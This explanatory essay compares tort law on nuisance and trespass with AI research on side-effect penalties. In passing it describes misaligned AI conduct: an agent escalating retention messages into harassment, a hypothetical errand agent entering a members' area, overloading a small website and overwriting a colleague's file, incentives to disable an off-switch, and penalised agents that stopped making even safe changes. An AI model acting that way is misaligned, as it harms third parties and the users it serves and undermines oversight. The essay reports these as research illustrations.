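# What nuisance and trespass law teaches about defining acceptable side effects for AI agents

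## What is an AI agent's side effect, and why compare it with a quarrel between neighbours?

An AI agent is a computer program, sometimes with a robot body, that acts to achieve a goal somebody has set for it. It may carry boxes across a warehouse, or book flights and fill in web forms. A side effect is any change the agent causes that is not part of its task. Some side effects are harmless, but others affect third parties, who neither built the agent nor use it.

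Judges in England and the United States have long dealt with a similar problem between people. The law of trespass covers entering or touching someone else's property without permission. The law of nuisance covers, among other things, activities that spoil the use of the land next door, with smoke, noise or (in a recent English case) a crowd of sightseers. English courts have heard nuisance cases since at least the thirteenth century, and have had to decide how much of this a neighbour must put up with. The designers of AI agents must now make a comparable decision about the changes nobody asked their agents to make.

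### Agents, rewards and policies

Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, define an AI agent as an artificial entity that acts on an objective so as to change the state of its environment. The agent works in a loop. It takes in information about its surroundings and selects an action, which changes the surroundings and therefore the information it takes in next. A language model that only writes text does not act on the world in this way, because nothing else changes until a person reads the text and acts on it. With a browser and an email account, the same model can change its surroundings without that person.

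Reinforcement learning trains programs by trial and error. The designer states the goal as a reward function, which *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) describes as a function that assigns a value to every combination of state and action. A state is one way the agent's surroundings might be, and the agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state. Training adjusts the policy to collect as much reward as possible.

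Suppose a robot earns 10 points for carrying a box across a room and loses 1 point for every second it takes. The straight route takes four seconds and earns 6 points, while a detour takes six seconds and earns 4. A well-trained robot takes the straight route. If something fragile stands on that route, both scores stay the same, because the reward function has no term for fragile things.

Many newer agents run on large language models and receive their task as a sentence of English. This helps, because the model has learned a good deal about what people usually mean, but it does not remove the difficulty. Specifying the right behaviour for every possible input and output is impractical for language models too, according to *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025), partly because there are too many real situations to list and partly because human values are hard to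 turn into a reward function.

### The vase

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the standard example of a side effect. A robot has to move a box across a room, and a vase of water stands in its path. If the robot is rewarded only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over, even though nothing has malfunctioned and nobody meant any harm.

The designer can subtract points for a broken vase, but cannot list in advance every other disruption the robot might cause, such as shorting out an electrical socket or damaging the walls. Amodei and colleagues argue that an objective that concerns one aspect of a large environment implicitly expresses indifference to everything else in it. The agent may then cause major disruption for "even a tiny advantage" in the task. They did not claim to have discovered the problem. They credit an earlier informal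 discussion of "low impact agents", and they see a resemblance to the frame problem, an old puzzle in AI about how to state economically all the things that an action leaves unchanged.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" gives two reasons why a general remedy for side effects might exist. First, side effects tend to be bad on average, because the world is often arranged the way people want it; the vase is on the floor because someone put it there. Second, very different tasks can have similar side effects. A painting robot and a cleaning robot should both leave the furniture standing. The paper therefore first proposes an impact penalty, which reduces the agent's reward when it changes its environment.

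Yet they also noticed that change is only a stand-in for the real concern, negative externalities, which is the economists' term for harms that an activity imposes on people outside it. If everyone likes a side effect, they wrote, there is no need to avoid it. Whether a side effect is acceptable therefore depends on the people it affects, and we can't learn who owns the vase, or whether its owner minds, by measuring how much the room has changed.

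### Mild and severe, lasting and passing

*Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) sorts harmful side effects by seven properties, of which severity, reversibility and frequency are the most relevant to the comparison with law.

Severity ranges from effects that people can largely ignore to failures so dangerous that the operator must withdraw the system. The authors conjecture that many cases lie in between, such as a self-driving car that does not slow down for puddles and soaks pedestrians. This harms the pedestrians but is unlikely to get the car withdrawn. Reversibility concerns whether anyone can undo the effect. Someone can paint over a mark on a wall, even if the robot that made it cannot, but a broken vase stays broken. Frequency depends on where the agent works as well as on what it does. A robot that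 dirties rugs by pushing boxes over them rarely causes trouble in most buildings, but does so constantly in a carpeted one.

The other properties are whether the agent could have avoided the effect, whether the effect follows every time or only sometimes, whether the agent can observe it, and whether it stops the agent from finishing its task. Avoidability matters because, if every road to the destination has puddles, the designer has to decide how much delay to accept to keep pedestrians dry. Even an agent that can observe the scratch it made on a wall may have no information that scratches are unwelcome.

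Some side effects occur because a system lacks information, not because its goal was badly chosen. Self-driving cars in Boston stopped for seagulls that would not move. Users wanted the cars to avoid obstacles, but the system lacked the information that a car can edge forward and startle the birds, which engineers later added. Saisubramanian and colleagues collected this case and more serious ones. In South Korea, for example, a robot vacuum cleaner caught the hair of a woman asleep on the floor, a danger that emerged only after such machines went on sale in Asia.

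The detailed taxonomy describes what happens to the world but not the relation between the people involved. According to the paper, when harm is unavoidable, the balance between finishing the task and sparing the surroundings depends on the user's tolerance for side effects. In the puddle example, though, the user is dry inside the car, while the person on the pavement, whose tolerance is the one that counts, has no say in the settings.

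### Some words from the law

Tort law routinely deals with relations of this kind. A tort is a civil wrong, other than a breach of contract, for which the injured person can sue. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of the Common Law of Torts* stresses that tort duties do not depend on any prior agreement, so everyone has a right against everyone else not to be carelessly injured or have their property entered without permission. Common law is the family of legal systems descended from English law, including the American ones, in which judges developed most of tort law by deciding private disputes one at a time. The person who sues is called the claimant in England and the plaintiff in America, and the person sued is the defendant.

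Trespass to land means entering, staying on or interfering with another person's land without permission. The claimant does not have to show any damage. A private nuisance is a substantial and unreasonable interference with another person's use and enjoyment of land. The hard part is deciding which interferences are unreasonable. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right that the public shares, such as the right to pass along a road.

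A claimant who wins usually wants either damages or an injunction. Damages are money that the court orders the defendant to pay as compensation. The official glossary to the *Civil Procedure Rules* for England and Wales defines an injunction as a court order that either forbids someone to do something or makes them do it.

*Fearn v Tate Gallery*, decided by the UK Supreme Court in 2023, illustrates most of these terms. In 2016 the Tate Modern, a public art gallery in London, opened an extension with a viewing platform on its top floor. At least half a million people a year visited the platform for the view, and from its south side they could see straight into neighbouring flats with glass walls. Some waved or took photographs, and a few used binoculars. The flat owners sued in private nuisance and asked for an injunction or, failing that, damages. They lost in two lower courts, which gave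 different reasons, then won in the Supreme Court by three judges to two. The Supreme Court sent the choice of remedy back to the High Court.

### What the two problems have in common

The Tate's aim was lawful and popular, and it did not include exposing other people's living rooms. AI safety researchers would call that exposure a side effect. AI agents cause side effects in the same way. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) describes a company that tells its agent to reduce the number of customers who cancel. The agent finds that guilt-laden follow-up messages reduce cancellations, and escalates until the messages amount to harassment. The company's aim was unobjectionable, but the agent harmed the people who received the messages.

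Those recipients are easy to overlook in the technical literature. Riedl and Desai point out that computer science usually models two parties, the programmer or user and the agent, and has thought too little about third parties. For example, *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026), a paper on agents that operate a computer, counts a behaviour as unintended when it departs from what the user would have accepted, and tells people labelling examples to work out what that user could reasonably expect. It considers harm to outsiders only through a separate condition, that the act must breach a safety principle such as confidentiality. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) similarly criticises research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people want) as too narrow, and draws on the law of agency, which governs people who act on another's behalf.

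The remaining similarity is that neither case comes with a complete list of harms to avoid. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, a computer scientist and a legal scholar, explain this using contract law. They imagine hiring a person to carry the boxes under a contract that pays per box and does not mention vases. If a vase is in her way, she walks round it, because law and custom add implied terms to the contract, and because she can expect to pay for a broken vase, lose future work or feel ashamed. Adding "do not break vases" to the contract would not have solved the problem. If the boxes hold equipment that trauma patients urgently need, nobody cares about the vase, unless perhaps it is sacred to those patients. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that gaps in a reward function, like gaps in a contract, are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

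Their comparison works best when the vase belongs to the employer. If it belongs to the family next door, the family and the mover have no contract whose gaps could be filled. Nor could the mover make a contract with everybody who might suffer. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, no driver can negotiate beforehand with all the people whom the side effects of driving might injure. Tort law governs those relations. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield do count others affected by an agent among the people whose values matter, but they do not discuss trespass or nuisance. Extending the comparison to those torts goes beyond their argument, and each step of the analogy needs to be justified.

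### Before and after

The comparison is strained from the start because a court mostly judges afterwards, while a designer has to decide beforehand. When *Fearn* reached trial, the judge could hear how many people visited the platform and what they did there. Whoever writes an agent's reward function or instructions has no such evidence about places the agent has yet to visit. A judge who has heard the facts can apply a word like "unreasonable" much more easily than a program that must choose its next action in a fraction of a second.

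Legal theorists disagree about how far tort judgments are concerned with the past. On the corrective-justice view, a tort case puts right a wrong between two particular people, and the court reasons only about what happened between them. Economists treat the same judgment as an incentive for the next driver or factory owner to take more care. Courts also issue injunctions, which govern future conduct, and designers revise their systems after complaints. The contrast between courts looking back and designers looking ahead is therefore one of degree, though still large. Riedl and Desai observe that human agents face financial and even criminal penalties and software agents do not, so damages can act as an incentive only for the people who build or run the software.

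### A museum's errand

A museum wants to review its ticket prices, so one evening an employee asks an AI agent to collect the opening hours and prices from 300 other museums' websites by morning. With ten hours available, the agent could visit the sites one at a time and spend two minutes on each. But the employee didn't specify how fast it should work, or several other things.

One of the 300 is a small local museum with a cheap web server. The agent rapidly requests page after page, looking for a price list, and the site slows to a crawl for everyone else using it. Another museum keeps its current prices in a members' area. The agent gets in, reads the page and leaves without damaging anything. When it finds no prices on a museum's site, it sends an enquiry through the contact form, and someone at the museum has to spend a few minutes replying. Finally, it saves its results in a shared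 folder under a file name already in use, and overwrites a colleague's work. That colleague is also a third party, despite working in the same building as the user.

Bots have overloaded real websites too. *Are AI Bots Knocking Cultural Heritage Offline?* (Weinberg, 2025) reports a survey of cultural institutions with online collections, carried out for the GLAM-E Lab. Of the 43 that replied, 39 had seen a recent increase in traffic, and 27 of those attributed it to bots gathering data to train AI models. Some collections went offline under the load. Few of the institutions had been monitoring bot traffic, and many learned of the increase only when it overwhelmed their service, so the people affected can be poorly placed to object in time. The survey can't show how common the problem is, because, as Weinberg warns, institutions in trouble were more likely to answer. Nor can it show that an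 agent on a modest errand would cause the same problem, because these bots were harvesting whole sites, which burdens a site more than looking up a ticket price.

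## How do impact penalties measure and discourage side effects?

The impact penalty that Amodei and colleagues suggested for the robot and its vase needs two things from a designer. One is a way to measure how much the agent has changed the world. The other is a penalty weight, λ, which sets how heavily that change counts against success at the task. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, gave the agent's total reward at each step this form:

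$$r(s_t, a_t) - \lambda \, d(s_{t+1}; s'_{t+1})$$

Here $s_t$ is the state at time step $t$, $a_t$ is the action the agent takes, and $r$ is the task reward. The action leads to the state $s_{t+1}$. The baseline, $s'_{t+1}$, is the state that would have come about if the agent had done nothing, though researchers disagree about when the imagined inaction should begin. The deviation measure $d$ gives the distance between the two, and λ is zero or more. (Krakovna and colleagues write β for λ.)

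Subtracting a penalty for irreversible changes, instead of forbidding them, lets the balance between reward and penalty separate intended effects from side effects. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a robot asked to make an omelette. A ban on irreversible changes would stop the robot from breaking eggs, even though its owner wants the omelette. With a penalty, the large reward for the omelette can outweigh the loss of the eggs, while the few seconds saved by walking through a vase do not outweigh the loss of the vase.

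### Relative reachability

An obvious measure of change is how hard it would be to get back to the baseline. It fails as soon as the agent does anything irreversible, because the penalty is then at its maximum and stays there, whether the agent has broken one vase or a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues therefore looked at all the states the agent could still get to. They defined the reachability of a state $y$ from a state $x$ as

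$$\mathrm{reach}(x; y) = \max_{\pi} \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{N_\pi(x;y)}\right]$$

where π is a policy, $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps that policy takes to get from $x$ to $y$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over whatever happens by chance. The discount factor γ, a number above 0 and no greater than 1, makes distant states count for less. If γ is 0.9, a state three steps away has a reachability of 0.9³, or about 0.73. A state the agent can never get to has a reachability of 0. If γ is 1, distance does not matter, and reachability is just the chance of getting there at all.

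Relative reachability is the average loss of reachability compared with the baseline:

$$d_{RR}(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{s \in S} \max\big(\mathrm{reach}(s'_t; s) - \mathrm{reach}(s_t; s),\ 0\big)$$

$S$ is the set of all states and $|S|$ is the number of states. For each state $s$, the formula computes how much less reachable $s$ is from the agent's current state than from the baseline, counting any gain in reachability as zero. It then averages the results over all states.

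In a simple example, an agent has to get from position 1 to position 5 in a room with five positions and one vase. It can walk through 2, 3 and 4, which takes four steps. Or it can go to 2 and squeeze through a gap straight to 5, which takes two steps but knocks over the vase standing in the gap. A state consists of the agent's position and whether the vase has been knocked over, so there are ten states.

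When γ is 1 and the vase is intact, the agent can reach all ten states, because it can stand at any of the five positions and can either break the vase or leave it whole. Once the vase is broken, the agent can reach only five states. Compared with doing nothing, which would leave the vase whole, breaking it lowers the reachability of five states from 1 to 0 and leaves the other five unchanged, so the average loss is 5/10, or 0.5. The detour keeps all ten states reachable, so its loss is 0.

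Completing the task gives a reward of 1, and each step subtracts 0.1. If the penalty applies once, on arrival, the total reward is 1 − 0.2 − 0.5λ = 0.8 − 0.5λ for the shortcut and 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 for the detour. An agent that maximises its total reward therefore takes the detour only if λ exceeds 0.4.

| λ | Shortcut, vase broken | Detour, vase intact |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
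| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

If the gap were the only way through, the agent would get 0.8 − 0.5λ for using it and zero for standing still, so it would abandon the task once λ exceeded 1.6.

The penalty is 0.5 whether the agent breaks a jam jar or a Ming vase. Each further breakage also adds less to the penalty. With two vases, the room has twenty states. Breaking one vase puts ten of them out of reach, for a penalty of 0.5, and breaking both puts fifteen out of reach, for a penalty of 0.75. The penalty for breaking $k$ vases is 1 − 1/2ᵏ, so the tenth vase adds less than 0.001. Relative reachability does distinguish one broken vase from a hundred, but in a room like this, an agent that has already broken several faces almost no further penalty for breaking more. Krakovna and colleagues suggested giving each state its own weight, perhaps learned from human feedback, since people care about some states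 much more than others. That might fix both problems, but somebody would have to supply the values that the measure had seemed to make unnecessary.

### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced states with goals. The designer gives the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions, which stand for other things somebody might want it to do. The agent doesn't pursue them. It loses reward when an action changes how well it could pursue them:

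$$\mathrm{Penalty}(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left| Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing) \right|$$

$$\mathrm{Scale}(s) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} Q_i(s,\varnothing)$$

$$R_{\mathrm{total}} = R - \lambda \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Penalty}}{\mathrm{Scale}}$$

In these formulas, $s$ is the current state, $a$ is the action being considered, $\varnothing$ is doing nothing, and $n$ is the number of auxiliary goals. $Q_i(s,a)$ is the discounted reward the agent could expect under goal $i$ if it took action $a$ now and then pursued that goal as well as possible. $R$ is the task reward for that action, and $R_{\mathrm{total}}$ is the reward after the penalty. Because the penalty is divided by Scale, multiplying every auxiliary reward by ten does not change $R_{\mathrm{total}}$.

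Suppose the agent in the room has two auxiliary goals, putting flowers in the vase and standing at position 3, and each is worth 1 as long as the agent can still achieve it. Without discounting, stepping through the gap lowers the value of the flower goal from 1 to 0 and leaves the other at 1. The penalty is 1 + 0 = 1 and Scale is 1 + 1 = 2, so the agent loses 0.5λ. It again takes the detour only if λ exceeds 0.4, but only because exactly half of the goals need the vase. If standing at position 4 replaces the flower goal, the penalty for breaking the vase is zero, and no value of λ will make the agent take the detour.

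A designer who knew which goals mattered could put them in the reward function. Turner and colleagues hypothesized that this knowledge is often unnecessary, because an agent that can achieve one goal tends to be able to achieve others. Spilled paint, for example, interferes with every goal that requires a clean floor. An agent that preserves its ability to pursue random goals may therefore also preserve its ability to pursue the goal its designers should have specified.

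Their penalty also counts gains in ability, to discourage the agent from disabling its off-switch. If doing nothing leads to shutdown, an agent that disables the switch can pursue nearly every goal better than it otherwise could, and a penalty that counts only losses would not apply. But as Krakovna and colleagues note, counting gains also makes it harder for the agent to bring about changes that people would welcome.

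### Future tasks

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, tried to derive a measure from a reason for disliking side effects. Their reason was that people may want the agent to do something else in the same place afterwards, and a robot that has broken the vase can't put flowers in it tomorrow. They therefore paid the agent a bonus for the future tasks it could still do:

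$$r_{aux}(s_T) = \beta \, D(s_T) \sum_i F(i) \, \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{\max(N_i(s_T),\, N_i(s'_T))}\right]$$

$T$ is the current time step, $s_T$ is the agent's state, and $s'_T$ is the state it would be in if it had done nothing since the start. Each future task $i$ consists of reaching one particular state. $F(i)$ is the probability of being given that task, which in the paper is $1/|S|$ for every task. $N_i(s)$ is the number of steps the best policy needs to complete task $i$ from state $s$. $D(s_T)$ is 1 if the current task is over and 1 − γ otherwise. β takes the place of λ and sets how much weight future tasks get relative to the current one.

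Because of the maximum in the exponent, the agent collects the bonus for a task only when both it and an imaginary double, which has done nothing so far, have reached the goal. So it gains nothing by preserving options that would have disappeared anyway. Without this condition, it could earn a bonus by taking food away from someone who was about to eat it.

In a deterministic environment, the bonus gives the agent the same incentives as relative reachability. If the agent needs $n$ steps to complete a task and its idle double needs $n'$, the bonus for that task is the smaller of $\gamma^n$ and $\gamma^{n'}$, and the relative reachability penalty is $\gamma^{n'}$ minus the bonus. The two add up to $\gamma^{n'}$, which the agent cannot change, so adding the bonus to the reward ranks the agent's options the same way as subtracting the penalty. In the room example, with γ at 1, the detour gets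 a bonus of β and the shortcut gets 0.5β. The agent prefers the detour if 0.6 + β is greater than 0.8 + 0.5β, so β must exceed 0.4, the same threshold as before.

### Small boards and a larger game

The early experiments used gridworlds, small boards on which the agent moves one square at a time. Turner and colleagues built or borrowed five. In one, the agent had to reach a goal without wedging a crate in a corner, and in another, without bumping into a person pacing back and forth. The others tested whether it would disable its off-switch, undo its own good work, or interfere with a process already under way. The agent earned 1 for completing the task. If it caused the side effect, the experimenters recorded a score of −2, which the agent could not observe. They drew 30 auxiliary reward functions at random and set λ to 0.67.

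The full version of Turner and colleagues' method achieved the best outcome in all five worlds. An ordinary learner without a penalty failed in three, and relative reachability failed in two. Turner and colleagues attributed relative reachability's failures to other design choices, such as the baseline, and expected it to pass all five tests if it used the same choices as their method. They were surprised by how little information the penalty needed. Five random goals were enough in the crate world, although none had been chosen with crates in mind.

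In the same experiments, setting λ above 1 stopped the agent from ever finishing its task. Reaching the goal ended the episode, after which the agent could pursue no auxiliary goals. Penalty then equalled Scale, so Penalty/Scale was 1 and finishing was worth 1 − λ, which is negative when λ exceeds 1.

The future-tasks experiments tested agents on tasks that require irreversible steps. In a puzzle with two boxes and two coins, the coins vanish on collection, so the agent can never restore the starting state. An agent rewarded only for being able to return there had no incentive to avoid further side effects after collecting a coin. It caused two per episode, as many as an agent with no such reward. The exact future-tasks method caused none, but it ran out of memory on a version with three boxes and three coins. In that version, a neural network that approximated the method caused about one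 side effect per episode, compared with three for the unpenalised agent.

*SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a benchmark for side effects based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many live neighbours they have. SafeLife has billions of possible states, compared with dozens in the gridworlds. A disturbance in one place can spread, and the agent can upset a moving pattern just by walking up to it. The paper warned that relative reachability and attainable utility needed more research before anyone could apply them to large, changing worlds.

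In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) used a single auxiliary reward function. They let an agent move at random for 100,000 steps, trained a neural network to compress its observations into one number, and used that number as the auxiliary reward. The agent then learned tasks such as growing grey cells in marked places or clearing red ones. The task reward did not depend on the green cells that were also present. The side-effect score compared where the green cells ended up with where they would have been without the agent.

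| SafeLife task | Side effects, as a share of the unpenalised agent's | Task reward, compared with the unpenalised agent's |
|---|---|---|
| Grow grey cells | 27.8% | higher |
| Grow grey cells among more green ones | 63% | lower |
| Grow grey cells while yellow ones appear at random | 39% | 111% |
| Remove red cells | about 75% | about the same |

Another agent, trained for comparison, received a cruder penalty for every cell that differed from its starting condition. This agent disturbed fewer green cells on two of the four tasks, but it consistently earned less reward, and where yellow cells kept appearing it usually wandered and earned nothing. At least in this game, preserving options was a better compromise than penalizing every change.

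These results are respectable but limited. The main comparison tested agents on the same levels they had trained on. Using four or eight auxiliary rewards should have helped, but it gave worse results than using one, and Turner and colleagues could not say why. When they raised λ far enough, the agent stopped moving. Turner has since warned, in a note added to a web post also called *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, that it is a misconception to treat reward functions as specifying an agent's goals. Reward adjusts an agent's behaviour during training, but it does not necessarily make the agent seek more reward. If so, the arithmetic of the vase describes an ideal maximiser, and a real agent trained with λ at 0.6 might still break a vase in an unfamiliar room.

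### The measure and the weight

Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, doubt that any measure of change can work without a judgment about which changes are bad. They imagine an AI system running a chemical plant, with a penalty on the mass of waste it releases. If one reaction produces a kilogram of poison and another, equally productive, produces three kilograms of oxygen, the system will choose the poison whenever the penalty's weight, λ, is above zero. Raising λ far enough shuts the plant down but never makes the system prefer the oxygen. If the system found a free way to capture carbon dioxide, the penalty would discourage that too.

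One reply is that mass is a poor measure, because poison destroys options as well as adding weight. A measure of lost options would catch some of the harm, provided that the model of the world includes the people and fish downstream. Lindner and colleagues consider a related reply, choosing the auxiliary goals in attainable utility preservation to reflect what the designer values. They accept that this allows the measure to tell good effects from bad. But the designer must then write value functions that are correct in every state, and may get them wrong in the same way as the original reward. The objection is serious but not fatal, because a rough list of things worth protecting, applied across many tasks, may still be easier to write than a complete reward function for each.

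A designer might start with a high λ, at which the agent does nothing, and lower it until the agent becomes useful. *Conservative Agency* suggested that this would reduce the risk of deploying an agent that was not cautious enough. Lindner and colleagues raise the practical objection that the useful range may be so narrow that the designer skips over it.

Suppose the detour in the room now requires the agent to shove a heavy chest into a corner, with a loss of 0.35 on the same scale. The detour is then worth 0.6 − 0.35λ, the shortcut is still worth 0.8 − 0.5λ, and standing still is worth 0. The agent takes the detour only if λ lies between about 1.33 and 1.71. A designer who tries λ = 3, then 2, then 1 sees the agent stand still at 3 and 2 and break the vase at 1. If the loss from the chest were 0.4, no value of λ would produce the detour.

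Smaller steps help when a useful range exists, and so does testing in a simulation, where a broken vase does no harm. Lindner and colleagues recommend testing in a series of increasingly realistic environments. They also suggest having the agent ask its designer for guidance when the penalty is high, instead of letting the penalty alone determine what it does.

### Language-model agents

Few researchers have applied these penalties to agents built on language models. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) explains that the existing measures require observable states, which limits them to simple settings such as gridworlds. Nobody can list the states of the internet, let alone compute which ones an agent with a browser could still reach. According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), researchers have mostly addressed the side effects of language-model agents during evaluation,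 for example by giving an agent simulated tools and watching for risky actions.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) builds most directly on attainable utility preservation. It keeps that method's structure but replaces the auxiliary goals with overseers, which can be smaller language models that score each possible action. An action's penalty is the total difference between the overseers' scores for it and their scores for a cautious default. Using overseers removes the need to compute reachable futures.

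Overman and Bayati also adjust λ automatically. The designer chooses a tolerable rate of violations, α. After each action, λ changes by η(ℓ − α), where ℓ is the observed loss, from 0 to 1, and η sets the size of the adjustment. If α and η are both 0.1, a full violation raises λ by 0.09 and a clean step lowers it by 0.01, so nine clean steps cancel one full violation. Overman and Bayati prove that the long-run rate of violations settles at or below α if the default action is harmless and the system can observe each loss.

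A test of this approach used MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text adventure games that record ethical violations such as deception and theft. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the available moves, and five overseers running on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 scored them on values such as honesty and fairness. In ten runs of one game, the player without a penalty had a violation rate of 21.5% and an average reward of 54. With a target of 10%, the violation rate was 10.9% and the average reward was 49. With a target of 15%, the violation rate was 12.7% and the average reward was 55.5, so some reduction in violations came without a lower average reward, though rewards varied considerably between runs.

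This addresses much of the complaint about tuning λ. But the method learns from violations only after they happen, and Overman and Bayati acknowledge that it suits a steady rate of small harms better than a rare catastrophe. Somebody also has to decide that 10% is tolerable. The moral judgement in the experiment comes from the overseers and the list of violations. The penalty still measures only distance from the default, so it would apply even to an action that every overseer rated far better than the default.

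Other recent work also focuses on irreversibility but doesn't weigh it against reward. *Revisable by Design* (2026) sorts an agent's actions into those that change nothing, those the agent can undo exactly, those it can only compensate for, and those it can do nothing about. It argues that better tools can move an action from one class to another, for instance by adding a way to cancel a booking, but a better model can't. *POLAR* (2026) uses a similar scheme to score actions. An action that can be undone exactly gets full marks, one with a partial remedy loses marks for what the remedy doesn't restore, and one with an effect outside the system gets zero. *Can You Undo It?* (2026), which cites relative reachability as a precedent, describes *POLAR* as blocking any action that scores below a threshold. In *CASEL* (2026), an action's class determines which safeguards are available, such as a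 trial run or human approval, but isn't used to estimate the action's cost.

Penalties can still make language-model agents timid. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) studied agents that do each other favours that bypass the intended workflow, and compared their behaviour with and without a harm penalty backed by repeated feedback about harm. Some agents found safer ways to help, such as granting narrower permissions. Others stopped making changes, in one case even though the original favour had been safe, much like the SafeLife agent that stopped moving. These cases are illustrative and too few to show how often each response occurs.

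### Lost options and wronged people

Relative reachability counts the states that *the agent* can still reach, and attainable utility preservation tracks the goals that *the agent* could still pursue. The relative reachability formula includes neither ownership nor permission. Suppose a robot takes a neighbour's vase and keeps it safe in a cupboard. The robot can put the vase back at any time, so with γ at 1 its penalty is zero, even though the neighbour no longer has the vase. If the robot smashes the vase instead, the penalty is 0.5, whether the neighbour asked it to or begged it not to.

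The future-tasks method has the same gap for a different reason. It protects the agent's ability to do tasks that somebody might later give it, and a third party gives it no tasks. Protecting a wide range of possible tasks will often protect third parties as well, since most people want their property left intact, but only by coincidence. An approach that Lindner and colleagues attribute to Zhang, Durfee and Singh comes closer to asking permission, because the agent asks a human overseer which features of its surroundings it may change. However, the overseer may not own the property in question.

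The museum errand from earlier shows how much this leaves out. Without a backup, overwriting the colleague's file would count as a loss, but no more of one than overwriting the agent's own discarded draft. The agent's requests make the small museum's website unusable for everyone else for an evening, but the site recovers once they stop, so a measure of permanent losses doesn't include the outage. In the members' area, the agent reads a page without changing any files, so the penalty is zero whatever the value of λ.

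## When is crossing a boundary wrong even if nothing is damaged?

An impact penalty misses the agent's visit to the members' area, but a comparable visit to a field would be trespass. The owner has to prove only that the visitor entered deliberately and without permission.

### Entry and permission

The classic English authority is *Entick v Carrington* (1765). Four of the King's messengers entered the house of John Entick, a writer whom the government suspected of seditious libel. They searched it for four hours and took papers. Lord Camden, the judge, held that "every invasion of private property, be it ever so minute, is a trespass", even if it does no damage. The messengers had a warrant from a minister, Lord Halifax, but the court found no law that empowered him to issue it.

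Trespass requires the visitor to intend the entry, but not to intend any wrong. In both England and the United States, a walker who crosses a farmer's field honestly believing it is common land is a trespasser, but someone thrown over the fence by a bully is not. American law generally does require harm if the entry was careless rather than intentional.

*Jacque v Steenberg Homes* (Wisconsin, 1997) shows how seriously a court may take a trespass that does no damage. Steenberg had to deliver a mobile home in winter, when deep snow covered the private road to the site. The easy route crossed a field belonging to Lois and Harvey Jacque, an elderly couple who had refused permission several times. The company's workers cleared a path through the field and hauled the home across anyway. A jury awarded one dollar in nominal damages, which recognize that a right was violated when there is no loss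 to compensate, and 100,000 dollars in punitive damages, which punish and deter.

The trial judge struck out the 100,000 dollars in punitive damages, because Wisconsin courts had allowed such damages only alongside compensation for actual harm. The state's Supreme Court restored the award. In the court's view, the Jacques had lost something real, the right to decide who crossed their land, and the 30-dollar fine that Steenberg had paid would hardly deter a company that saves money by trespassing. As a penalty on a side effect, the fine was too small to make the company choose another route. The 100,000 dollars was large enough, but the jury awarded it to punish the company for ignoring a refusal, not for any lasting change to the field.

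Permission, which lawyers call consent or a licence, makes the same entry lawful. An owner can give it without saying anything. A path to a front door implies that callers may walk up, knock, and leave if nobody answers. But permission has limits. In 1927 an English judge, Lord Justice Scrutton, remarked that an invitation to use the staircase is not an invitation to slide down the banisters. In *Florida v Jardines* (2013), a police search case, the US Supreme Court held that officers exceeded the usual permission by bringing a drug-sniffing dog to a porch, although they stood where any caller might stand. The owner can usually withdraw permission, and the visitor then has a reasonable time to leave.

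### Weaker protection for goods

American law treats a computer server as movable property. The law of trespass to movable property (called trespass to goods in England and trespass to chattels in America) protects owners less than the law of trespass to land does. In *Intel v Hamidi* (California, 2003), a former Intel engineer, Ken Hamidi, had sent six emails criticising the company to as many as 35,000 employees over nearly two years. Intel told him to stop and tried to filter out his messages, but he got round the filters by using different computers.

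The trial court issued an injunction. The California Supreme Court overturned it by four votes to three, because the emails had neither damaged Intel's computers nor impaired their working. Intel had lost staff time while people read and discussed the messages. The majority did not count that as an injury to the computers, any more than an upsetting letter injures the letterbox. (In *eBay v Bidder's Edge*, three years earlier, a federal court had stopped a bot that sent far more traffic.)

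One reason for the difference is that owners can protect their goods themselves. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, allows an owner to use reasonable force against even harmless meddling with goods, and treats that as enough protection when no harm is done. A server's owner can similarly use a password or a block. English law is less settled on whether deliberate interference with goods must cause damage to be a wrong. In California, an unwanted visit to a server may be lawful even if it would be a wrong on a field.

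### What it costs to know

Thomas Merrill's *Trespass, Nuisance, and the Costs of Determining Property Rights* (1985) gives an economic explanation for the strict rule about land. Courts apply trespass law almost mechanically, but in nuisance cases they must judge how serious an interference is and what justifies it. Merrill argued that the mechanical rule suits cases in which the parties can easily find each other and bargain. If Steenberg valued the short cut enough, it could offer to pay the Jacques, who could name a price or refuse. When smoke drifts over a thousand houses, no one can negotiate with every household, so a court has to weigh the interference against its justification.

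*Exclusion and Property Rules in the Law of Nuisance* (Smith, 2004) puts more weight on information. A boundary is a crude signal, but it protects every use an owner might make of the land without anyone having to list those uses. A driver can obey "keep out" by knowing only where the boundary runs and whether the owner has agreed to the crossing. The driver would need to know much more to decide whether the crossing is justified on balance, including what the Jacques do with the field, how well frozen soil bears weight, what the detour costs, and how many other drivers have an equally good excuse. Courts would need the same information afterwards, and it would cost more to get.

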